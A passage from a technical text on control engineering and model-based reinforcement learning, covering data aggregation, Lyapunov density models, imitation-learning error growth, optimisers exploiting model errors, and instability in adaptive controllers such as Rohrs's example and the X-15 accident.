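where ε_plan is now an average over the rounds and ε_class is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the combined data. The algorithm therefore either finds a good controller or reveals, through a high error on the combined data, that the designer needs a better class of models. This assumes that planning works well in each round and that the exploration source covers the states good controllers visit. The guarantee does not extend to the last controller in the sequence, although in Ross and Bagnell's experience it often performs equally well.

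In one test of the algorithm, a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four inputs had to hover despite strong random forces, with and without a one-step delay that the linear model could not represent. Data aggregation learned to hover well with all three exploration sources, while fitting the model once worked with only one source in each version of the task. Data aggregation eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller relied on an exact linear approximation at the hover point. The random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and the aggregated data gave a better linear model of the states it visited.

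An earlier method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved at first and then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration, which they try to prevent by splitting evenly between the two kinds of data.

On a physical plant, data aggregation carries a risk that the formula leaves out, because the early rounds run controllers based on poor models. In the hover task, Ross and Bagnell ended any training flight that strayed too far, because someone would have had to rescue a real helicopter at that point. Rescuing an unstable plant requires a trusted controller and a state still within the recoverable set.

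### Keeping the plant where the data are

The opposite approach restricts the controller to states and inputs that are well covered by the training data. A simple version estimates the density P(x, u) of that data and forbids any input u for which P(x, u) is below a threshold c. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail because an input may be common in the data and still lead to a state where every available input is rare.

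One example is a game on a line of whole numbers. The player starts at 0 and earns more for moving right. The recorded games include many moves in both directions, but from positive positions every recorded move goes right. At the right-hand end, players tried many different moves once each. At the left-hand end, they always stayed put. A planner that looks ten steps ahead and checks only the density of the data will start to the right if the end is ten steps away. By the time the sparse data at the end come within its horizon, the planner has no recorded way back. A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem, because for every horizon there is a data set on which the planner fails.

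A Lyapunov density model looks at the whole future instead. It gives each state and input the value

G(x, u) = min over future inputs of max over time of [−log P]

which describes the lowest data density that the plant will meet if all later inputs are chosen as well as possible. If the controller uses only inputs with G(x, u) ≤ −log c, then at every later step some input will keep the density at c or above. The permitted states resemble the recoverable set, with sparse data taking the place of physical failure.

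Kang and colleagues compute G by starting from −log P and repeatedly applying

G(x, u) ← max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }

In practice, a neural network learns G from the recorded transitions, so the method needs no separate model of the plant.

The size of the region where a controller can keep the plant close to its training data depends on how the engineer collected that data. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with an unstable plant that spirals outwards without control. With random inputs centred on zero, the recorded states cover a wide area, but strong inputs are rare, so the plant can remain in the densest part of the data only very close to the origin. With data from a noisy stabilising controller, it can remain in most of the densest region.

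The guarantee assumes a plant without noise and an exact G. Kang and colleagues also bound the effect of learning errors, but the bound for the version they use in practice weakens with each step into the future. They tested that version with MPC in simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a diabetes patient. Without a constraint, MPC rarely succeeded. Limits based on data density or on disagreement between several models helped, and the Lyapunov density model gave the best results on all three tasks. The threshold still needed tuning, because the hopper fell over with a loose one and stood still with a very strict one.

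The model can still be wrong near its training data, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If the data were recorded under u = −0.5x with no test signal, the only input they contain for any state is the old controller's command, so the constraint would keep the plant stable by preventing any change to the controller. The method therefore works best with data that already contain several safe ways of controlling the plant. In *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty*, Castaneda Garcia-Rozas (2023) develops a related constraint that works on raw sensor data such as camera images.

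### When a policy copies an expert

A policy learned without a model of the plant can also move the plant away from its training data. In imitation learning, the policy copies the inputs that an expert (a person or an existing controller) chose in recorded demonstrations. Small errors in the copied inputs take the plant to states the expert never visited, where the policy has no demonstrations to copy.

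In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the plant is stable both without control and under the expert's control.

The proof centres on two linear plants, each with two states and its own expert. The demonstrations contain only motion along the second state, where the plants and experts look identical, so the imitator has to guess how to respond to a deviation in the first state. Let a be the strength of that response. For one choice of the proof's parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a on one plant and by a − 0.875 on the other. Stability requires both factors to lie between −1 and 1, but they always differ by 2.375, so any choice of a makes at least one plant unstable.

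Both plants would stay stable with no input, but then the imitator would not be copying the expert. The full construction adds a nonlinear task that the imitator can learn only approximately, and its errors on that task create the initial deviation in the first state.

For such stable plants, the extra cost after n steps is at least proportional to 1.05ⁿ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ⁿ is about 130 after 100 steps. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor is 2ⁿ, which is about a million after 20 steps.

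Both results are worst cases over specially constructed plants, and they assume that the imitator is given only the demonstrations, not the plant's dynamics. The result for stable plants holds for any training method that returns a smooth policy without memory whose random variation, if any, is the same in every state. The result for unstable plants covers every kind of policy, including those with memory, but its proof requires a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

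The argument depends on continuous inputs, such as torques or steering angles, because an imitator almost always copies them with a slight error. An imitator that chooses among a limited number of options, such as chess moves or words, can often match the expert exactly, and earlier work showed that its errors then grow at most polynomially.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the stable plant they constructed. With standard imitation, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while performance on the plant got worse. Purely random inputs did better than every learned policy, because the plant's stability kept their effects from building up.

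Diffusion policies, which produce an input by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than standard imitation. Their deviations did not grow exponentially when they applied several inputs at a time without feedback, a technique called action chunking. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the plant's stability during each chunk. Chunking would not prevent this growth on an unstable plant, where deviations would increase until the next measurement.

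Better demonstrations can prevent the exponential growth even if the plant is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation is enough if the expert stabilises the plant, the policies are smooth, the training error is small and the demonstrations spread smoothly over the states around the expert's path. The bound on how much worse the learned controller performs than the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Adding random noise to the expert's commands during recording can provide this spread if the inputs can influence every state.

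## How optimisation exploits errors in the model

A controller that optimises its plans inside a learned model can leave the training data systematically, whereas an imitating policy leaves it by accident. The optimiser compares plans by the outcomes the model predicts, so it may choose a plan because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. The second case is called model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) identifies it as a primary challenge for robots that plan with learned models, because the search over inputs finds regions where the model is wrongly optimistic.

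### Why the winning plan tends to disappoint

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's error on each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest of 1,000 such draws averages about 3.2σ, so the model overrates the winning plan by about 3.2σ on average, even though it has no bias across the plans as a whole. This average error grows slowly with the size of the search, to about 3.9σ for 10,000 plans and 4.9σ for a million.

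Differences in real quality soften the effect. If the true outcomes also vary normally, with standard deviation s, the model overrates the winner of 1,000 plans by an average of

3.2 σ² / √(σ² + s²)

With s equal to σ, this is 2.3σ, and the planner's improvement over an average plan is 71% of what it would be with a perfect model. With s three times σ, the figures are 1.0σ and 95%. Ordinary random error therefore reduces this improvement only slightly when the plans differ a lot.

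Rare, large errors do more damage. A model might be exactly right about 999 plans but overrate one other so much that it ranks first. Someone testing plans at random would find the error about once in 1,000 tries, but the planner picks that plan every time. If the model underrated that plan instead, the planner would only miss an option.

Similar plans usually share part of their error, so 1,000 of them are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But planners can evaluate many plans. PlaNet, one of several planners compared in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), evaluates 1,000 plans in each of ten rounds at every time step. Each round samples around the plans that scored best under the model in the previous round, which concentrates the search where the model's predictions are most optimistic.

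### Shortcuts that exist only in the model

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a maze to illustrate how optimisation exploits model errors. One predicted path reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. An error in the model's prediction of a single step is enough to make this path look better than every real one.

An exploited error in a physical machine can look much more ordinary. Take the integrator from earlier, dx/dt = u, with feedback u = −kx and a delay τ of 20 milliseconds that the model leaves out. Let the cost be the total squared deviation after a sudden push of size 1. In the model this is 1/(2k), so a higher gain always looks better. On the plant it is

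(1 + sin kτ) / (2k cos kτ)

| Gain k (per second) | Cost in the model | Cost on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 37 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| 75 | 0.007 | 0.188 |

The plant's real cost is lowest at a gain of 37, and the plant becomes unstable at about 79. An optimiser that may use any gain up to 75 chooses 75, where the real cost is six times the minimum. If the limit is above 79, it chooses an unstable gain. Reacting faster lowers the cost in the model, but the model omits a delay that matters when the controller reacts fast, so the optimiser chooses gains at which the model is wrong. Adding a cost on the input would give the model a best gain too, but that gain need not be near 37.

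The running policies for BlackPanther2 that relied on torque its motors could not produce are another example.

### Models that reverse a ranking

In the table, the model prefers a gain of 75 to one of 37, and the plant does better with 37. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

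J_plant(π) > J_plant(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

where J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The size of the prediction errors does not enter the definition. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is safe, while a model with small errors in the wrong places is not.

The main theorem covers policies that choose their inputs at random, with adjustable probabilities. Suppose the designer chooses from a set that contains at least one such policy and every sufficiently small variation of it. Then any model that does not rank the whole set exactly as the plant does must reverse the order of at least one pair. The theorem excludes only cases in which all policies score the same on the plant or in the model. Outside those cases, a model cannot treat some unequal policies as ties and still get every other comparison right.

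The proof uses small changes to a policy. At each policy, one direction of change raises the plant's J fastest and one raises the model's J fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one J and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If they coincide throughout a small region, the model and the plant agree there. J is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so agreement in the small region implies agreement for all policies.

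The theorem also holds for the set of all near-optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so restricting the search to good policies does not help. It can fail for a short list of candidates, such as three hand-tuned controllers, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees such a list has an imperfect model that never reverses the order of two candidates.

The paper adapts its definition from work by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, where the model is correct but the reward function is an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants. The paper proves that a wrong reward function in the correct model can reproduce any reversed pair. The converse is false because some tasks allow reward hacking even though every model produces the same ranking.

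Exploitation may do little harm even on large policy sets, where the paper calls it "essentially unavoidable". The theorem shows that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the difference between the two may be negligible, and the optimiser may never have to choose between them. For example, with the certainty-equivalent controllers that Mania and colleagues studied, a slightly wrong linear model has a slightly wrong best gain. The model ranks that gain above the truly best one, but the plant's cost rises only in proportion to the square of the model error.

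### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε on the plant and by more than ε in the model. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and inputs, between the probabilities that the plant and the model give to any event at the next step. For any single policy, J on the plant and J in the model then differ by at most

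B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps whose rewards count. If the model reverses two policies by more than ε each way, its errors on them must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible while B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When ε is 1, the maximum reward for one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is then safe up to 11 steps. Extending the horizon about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

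The following example shows that the bound cannot be improved. A machine is either running or permanently broken, and it earns 1 for each step that it starts in working order. One input is harmless, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine at each step. The model has the two inputs swapped, so its predicted probability that the machine will survive the next step is off by only one percentage point. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the harmless input earns 100, but optimising against the model selects the other input, which earns about 50.

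All these results assume finitely many states and inputs, and a controller that knows the state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly measured plants to future work, and its formula does not carry over easily. Suppose a noise-free robot joint moves to 1.000 radians and the model predicts 1.001. The actual and predicted outcomes do not overlap, so δ takes its largest possible value, 1, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, however small the discrepancy. A version useful for machines would need to measure error in a way that treats 1.001 as close to 1.000, and to account for how the plant amplifies such differences from step to step. Even then, a limit on lost reward would not by itself guarantee a stable loop.

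### Short rollouts and replanning

Experiments have been more encouraging than the theory. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies for simulated robots on many short rollouts, each starting from a recorded state. For a one-legged hopper, the model's predicted reward for a trained policy closely tracked the reward the policy earned in the simulator that served as the plant. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real reward, whereas exploitation would make the model overestimate it.

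The best schedule for the hopper increased the rollout length from one step to 15 during training, and a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, although Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for that length. At 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

They also derived a bound on how far the plant's reward can fall short of the reward predicted from rollouts of k steps. Combining two of its terms gives

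shortfall ≤ 2 r_max [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts capture more of the new policy's consequences, which shrinks the first term, but they also accumulate more model error. The model is worth using roughly when ε_m is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best rollout length is about 11 steps. The bound is useful only for showing the direction of this trade-off, because with these numbers it allows a shortfall about 20 times the largest possible total reward.

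A designer who knows the model's error only on the old data has to allow for an extra 2ε_π. The bound is then lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues avoided this conclusion by measuring how the error grew as the policy changed, and they found that it grew more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

Spieler and Behnke report a similar finding from a planner that looks 15 steps ahead. On a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, the gaps between predicted and actual rewards were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning probably explain this, but did not test either separately. Their planner also adjusts only five plans, once each, whereas PlaNet evaluates 10,000. Having fewer plans to choose from should reduce overrating anyway.

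A short horizon helps because a path through a wall raises the predicted return only if the rollout lasts long enough to collect the reward on the other side. Rollouts that restart from recorded states also spend little time where data are missing, and their errors have few steps to grow. However, the reward beyond the horizon must still be estimated, usually with a learned value function, which predicts the total later reward from a given state and can itself be too optimistic. Spieler and Behnke point to evidence that TD-MPC2, a planner that looks only three steps ahead, overestimates these values.

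Replanning corrects the planner's starting state but does not change the model. A robot that plans a path through a wall stops at the wall, measures its position and may plan the same path again unless its software learns from the failure. Ibarz and colleagues recommend collecting more real data and refitting the model whenever the optimiser exploits an error, as in data aggregation. Janner and colleagues collected data and refitted their model throughout training, so their results provide little evidence about a policy optimised against a fixed set of recordings.

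### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

When designers cannot collect more data, they can try to keep the optimiser away from predictions based on little data. A common way to find these is to train an ensemble of models that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data each one receives. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Janner and colleagues picked a member at random for each step of a rollout, so a policy could not rely on errors specific to one model.

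Other methods use the disagreement in planning. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two that learn from a fixed data set. MOPO subtracts from the predicted reward a penalty proportional to the ensemble's disagreement, and MOReL stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

A penalty can work well if the uncertainty estimates are right. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good. For 990 of them the standard deviation of the model's error is 0.1, and for the other ten, which pass through poorly recorded states, it is 2. Without a penalty, the optimiser picks one of the ten almost every time. Subtracting two standard deviations of each plan's error from its predicted score reduces this to about one time in five.

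But a penalty also rules out good plans that are unfamiliar. Spieler and Behnke added one to TD-MPC2 after training and based it on disagreement between value functions rather than between models of the plant. Average scores fell on all three groups of eight tasks: from 657 to 652, from a 67% success rate to 62%, and from 761 to 166. A single reaching task caused nearly all of the last drop. The same penalty, added to a related planner that started from a better policy, raised the average on two groups and lowered it on the other.

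Disagreement also does not measure errors that all the members share, so a penalty based on it does not correct them. Suppose each plan's error has a part common to every model and a part that varies between models, each with standard deviation σ. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans, a single model overestimates that plan's score by 4.6σ on average. Averaging five models lowers this to 3.6σ, and averaging any number of them cannot bring it below 3.2σ.

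The data recorded under u = −0.5x are an extreme example. If an engineer fits several models to random samples of that record, choosing the smallest coefficients that fit, the models will be nearly identical, with coefficients close to (0.56, −0.28), and all will have the wrong sign for the effect of the input. Linear models trained by gradual adjustment from different starting weights would differ, because the data leave one combination of a and b undetermined and training does not change each model's starting value for it. But varying the starting weights does not help with the missing delay. If no model receives the past inputs, none can represent the delay, and all will lead to a gain that is too high.

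### Repairing the model from comparisons

*RENEW* tries to correct the exploitable errors without new recordings from the plant. A judge compares two predicted transitions and picks the more physically plausible one. The judge has to be asked about realism because, if asked which path solves a maze better, it might choose one that goes through a wall.

Let ℓ(A) be the log-probability that the model assigns to transition A. The method treats the probability that the judge prefers A to B as

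1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual answers as likely as possible. This raises the probability of plausible transitions relative to implausible ones. To save effort, the software asks mostly about states where an ensemble of three models disagrees, retrains on the answers, and measures the disagreement again.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes with a limit of 1,600 answers. On 10-by-10 mazes, targeted questions raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for evenly spread questions. On 20-by-20 mazes the advantage was smaller, 94.9% against 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted questions improved the original model, while evenly spread ones made it worse.

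Each comparison carries little information, however. Training a model from scratch took about a million answers to roughly match the error of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. On two small continuous tasks, a car on a hill and a two-link pendulum, evenly spread questions beat targeted ones in the setting that worked best for both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say this is partly because disagreement is a noisier guide to error in continuous spaces.

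The judge in all these tests was a program with access to the correct answer. The tests measured the model's prediction error and uncertainty but not control, so they do not show that a policy optimised in the repaired model would perform better. The method targets obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls. A person would struggle to see from a predicted movement that a motor responds 20 milliseconds too early, and if every model in the ensemble omits the delay, the omission will not trigger a query to the judge.

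### When better prediction gives worse control

The usual training objective contributes to the problem because it rewards accurate prediction, regardless of which errors matter to the controller. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely prediction accuracy is related to control performance. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and used each model for MPC. Models that predicted data from expert runs more accurately tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of states and inputs had no clear relationship with reward.

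Prediction error and control performance also diverged during training. For probabilistic models of the cart trained on the full range of data, control performance peaked and then declined, while prediction error on held-out data was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the training set. Stopping at the lowest prediction error would have kept a model that was worse for control than an earlier one.

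In a further experiment, Lambert and colleagues searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started from a cart model that gave a reward of 176 when used for control, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search lowered the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's fit to held-out data. The two models led to similar plans except for a brief moment, when a small change in prediction altered the input enough to spoil the run. The standard test of prediction would therefore not reject such a model, although a deliberate search does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

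One remedy is to give more weight to the data that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues multiplied each training error by a factor that fell exponentially with distance from an expert's trajectory. The controller for their cart then needed less data to learn the task, although results became more variable with large data sets. Training only on points very close to the trajectory made control worse, because the model had too little data on the states the cart reached when it strayed. The method also needs a good trajectory in advance, which designers often lack.

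Training the model directly for control performance would remove the mismatch in principle, but Lambert and colleagues note that such methods had proved hard to scale to complex plants. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of the remedies, still describes how best to learn the model as an open question.

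How much the mismatch matters also depends on whether the plant changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that mismatch is often acceptable for a single fixed task, where the model can specialise in the states that the current policy visits. When the environment changes, the specialised model is wrong where the controller now relies on it.

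## Controllers that keep learning while they run

Software can correct an outdated model by continually refitting it to new measurements, and engineers have built controllers that do this since the 1950s, first for aircraft. A control surface that barely turns an aircraft in thin air turns it sharply near the ground, so no single gain suits both conditions. An adaptive controller changes its own gains as measurements arrive. This adds a second feedback loop around the first, because the gains affect the plant's movement, which in turn changes them.

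### Following a reference model

One of the earliest update rules, the MIT rule of 1958, changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, recount that the rule caused instability when there was enough lag between the measured error and the adjustment. From the 1960s, researchers replaced it with rules derived from a proof of stability.

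The best-known result is model-reference adaptive control. A reference model states how the plant should respond to a command r, and the controller's parameters change in proportion to the error times a measured signal. For example, suppose the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u and the reference model is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The controller is

u = k r − θ y

where θ is the feedback gain and k the gain on the command. With θ = 1 and k = 1.5 the plant behaves exactly like the reference model, but the controller does not know these values. It starts from a guess and updates both gains using the error e = y − y_m:

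dθ/dt = γ e y

dk/dt = −γ e r

The number γ sets how fast the controller learns. If the output is positive and too high, θ rises and the feedback pushes the output down harder.

The stability proof combines the tracking error and the parameter errors in one quantity,

V = e² + (2/γ) [(θ − 1)² + (k − 1.5)²]

Substituting the plant equation and the update rules into dV/dt cancels every term that contains a parameter error, leaving dV/dt = −6e². V therefore never grows, so the error and both gains stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command. The gains need not reach 1 and 1.5, because V stops falling as soon as the error is zero.

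By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proofs of this kind for much larger classes of linear plants. All the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (the number of poles in its transfer function minus the number of zeros) and an upper limit on the number of poles. The digital versions also required any pure delay to be a known whole number of sampling periods. With these assumptions, a designer could ensure that the error responded to a wrong parameter with a phase shift of at most 90 degrees at every frequency. The cancellation in the proof depends on this limit, which a real plant with a few extra lags violates.

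### Rohrs's plant

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens then. A journal version followed under the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). Their plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer models only the first factor, the plant dy/dt = −y + 2u from above. The second factor looks harmless because it passes slow signals unchanged and its transients die out about 15 times as fast as those of the first factor.

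With only the first factor, the loop is stable for every positive θ. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, write out the characteristic polynomial of the real loop:

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458θ

For positive θ, all its roots have negative real parts if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458θ, so the loop is stable only for θ below about 17. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. A fixed controller with θ = 1 would be very safe, since its gain could rise about seventeenfold before the loop became unstable, but an adaptive controller can raise its own gain enough to use up that margin.

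### A command at the wrong frequency

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output moves in the opposite direction to its input. Rohrs and colleagues started the controller near the right gains, at θ = 0.65 and k = 1.14, and gave it the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The reference model's output lags this sine wave by only 79 degrees, so when the command is high, the plant's output is below the model's and the update rule raises k. This lowers the real plant's output further at those moments, so k rises faster.

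Rohrs and colleagues describe the effect as an infinite gain in the adaptation. The update rule multiplies the error by a signal and integrates the product, and the controller multiplies the result by the signal again. If the error is a sin ωt and the signal contains c sin ωt, the output of this chain contains

½ a c² t sin ωt

which grows with time even if the error does not. A phase shift of 180 degrees in the rest of the loop turns that growing signal into positive feedback. In the simulation, the swings and the gains grew steadily at first, then the plant went unstable within 20 seconds. A command of similar size at 8 radians per second, where the phase shift is 133 degrees, caused no instability. A designer can filter such frequencies out of the command, but not out of the disturbances. With a constant command of 2, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 16.1t at the output also destabilised the loop.

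### Slow drift

The second route to instability needs no particular frequency. Suppose the command is zero and a constant disturbance d adds to the measured output. The reference model's output is zero, so the error equals the measurement and the update rule becomes

dθ/dt = γ × (measurement)²

A square is never negative, so θ can only rise. A higher gain reduces the effect of the disturbance but never eliminates it. Once the output has settled, the measurement is d/(1 + 2θ). Rohrs and colleagues simulated this case with d = 3 and γ = 1, values for which θ climbs from 0.65 to the limit of 17 in about 800 seconds if the output stays settled while the gain drifts. Their simulation became unstable within 1,120 seconds, after looking steady for most of that time.

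The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance a tenth as large, instability would take about 22 hours to appear, so a short test could easily miss it.

The gains also drifted with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, although that frequency was safe in the command. The loop went unstable within 560 seconds. When Rohrs and colleagues replaced the omitted factor with a slower, less damped one, a disturbance only a fifth as large made the loop unstable in about the same time. The gains drifted more slowly, but the limit on θ was only about 4.4.

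The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The milder journal version accepts the algorithms where "safety nets", such as a switch to a known stable backup controller, can guarantee stability.

### What a varied command can repair

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström directly after the 1985 paper. Åström did not dispute the simulations but thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the cause. A constant command is too simple to determine two parameters. In Rohrs's example it fixes only the plant's steady response, which is correct whenever

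k = θ + 0.5

Every point on this line gives zero error, and a disturbance can push the gains along it until θ passes 17. A command with enough excitation to determine both gains remedies this. A single sine wave works if it is slow enough that the omitted factor doesn't matter and large enough to outweigh the disturbances. If the command lacks excitation, the software can add a test signal or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as a common-sense rule against fitting a model to bad data.

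Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this but warned against treating excitation as a complete solution. The command at 16.1 radians per second satisfies the usual definition of sufficient excitation, yet it destabilises the loop. Even with suitable excitation, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small model error. Georgiou and Smith later proved that a conventional adaptive controller has no margin in the gap metric, a relative of the Vinnicombe gap, so an arbitrarily small change in the plant can destabilise the loop (cited in Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, 2011).

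### Bursting

Drift can cause bursts of oscillation instead of permanent instability. A plant that has run quietly for a long time suddenly oscillates, then settles again.

The unstable plant used earlier, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), shows how. Suppose the software keeps estimating a and b, gives less weight to older data, and always chooses the gain K = (â − 0.5)/b̂, so that the model predicts deviations will halve at each step. With correct estimates, K is 0.7. But data recorded under one fixed gain are again consistent with a line of models, here â − 0.7b̂ = 0.5, all of which give the same gain. Noise can move the estimates far along this line without any visible effect.

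If b̂ drifts close to zero, a small error in â can change the gain enough to destabilise the plant. An error of 0.05 in â changes the gain from 0.7 to 0.75 when b̂ is 1, but to 2.37 when b̂ is 0.03. At a gain of 2.37, the real plant multiplies each deviation by −1.17, so the oscillation grows. The new gain also supplies the second equation that the data lacked, so the estimates return to about 1.2 and 1, and the gain returns to 0.7. The plant then becomes quiet, which allows the drift to begin again.

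Dobrokhodov and colleagues observed a burst when they connected a small unmanned aircraft's autopilot hardware to a flight simulation. A model-reference controller tracked slow turn commands well, but when the command's frequency rose to 1 radian per second, it began commanding turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in each direction. After about 20 seconds, one of its parameters had jumped to a new value and good tracking resumed. Limits inside the autopilot kept the simulated aircraft out of an abnormal flight condition.

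### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller had already played a part in a fatal accident before the proofs of the 1970s. The controller, called the MH-96, was on the third airframe of the X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how the MH-96 raised its gains until signs of instability appeared, in order to keep them as high as flight conditions allowed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* records that engineers had trouble with actuator rate limits and structural resonance while developing the system for flight.

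On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged and the nose drifted to the right. Meanwhile, ground control kept reporting that the flight looked good. Adams switched to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air but left the MH-96 engaged. The aircraft then entered a spin.

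The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. NASA's shorter account, *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, also says the adaptive system caused the oscillation as the aircraft fell into thicker air, where a given movement of a control surface has more effect.

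The controller therefore caused the last step but did not start the sequence. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to untested experimental equipment, and to aircraft systems and ground control that failed to alert the pilot. They judge that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillation, which disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented. They also list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, along with a design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control.

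The MH-96 had no rule that multiplied an error by a signal, and its gain was high by design. So the accident is evidence about raising gains close to the stability limit, not about slow parameter drift.

### Limits on the update rule

Most repairs from the 1980s and 1990s change the update rule so that a persistent error cannot raise the gain for ever.

A dead zone stops all updates while the error is below a threshold. It prevents drift if the disturbance alone cannot push the error above the threshold, so the designer has to know roughly how large disturbances can be. Errors smaller than the threshold remain uncorrected.

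Leakage, or σ-modification, adds a term that pulls the parameter back toward zero:

dθ/dt = γ e y − σθ

A bounded error can then raise θ only so far, but the leak also gradually removes the gain the controller has learned. Suppose the plant is dy/dt = y + u, which needs a gain above 1 to be stable, with zero command and γ = 1. If the output stayed near zero, the leak would bring θ below 1 and the output would grow again. The output therefore settles at ±√σ (±0.1 for σ = 0.01) rather than at zero, possibly after a series of shrinking bursts. A variant called e-modification replaces σ with ν|e|, so the leak stops when the tracking error is zero.

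Projection stops a parameter at the edge of a range the designer has chosen. Lippi's learning network also tracked well only when the software limited its updates. For Rohrs's plant, Hussain and colleagues set the limit at θ = 16.7, just below the point of instability. They prove that every signal then stays bounded for any bounded command and any starting state, provided θ starts inside the limits. In their simulation of the command at 16.1 radians per second, the plant stayed stable with projection and went unstable without it. θ took 1,377 seconds to come near its limit, whereas the original example went unstable within 20 seconds. The difference is probably because they kept k fixed.

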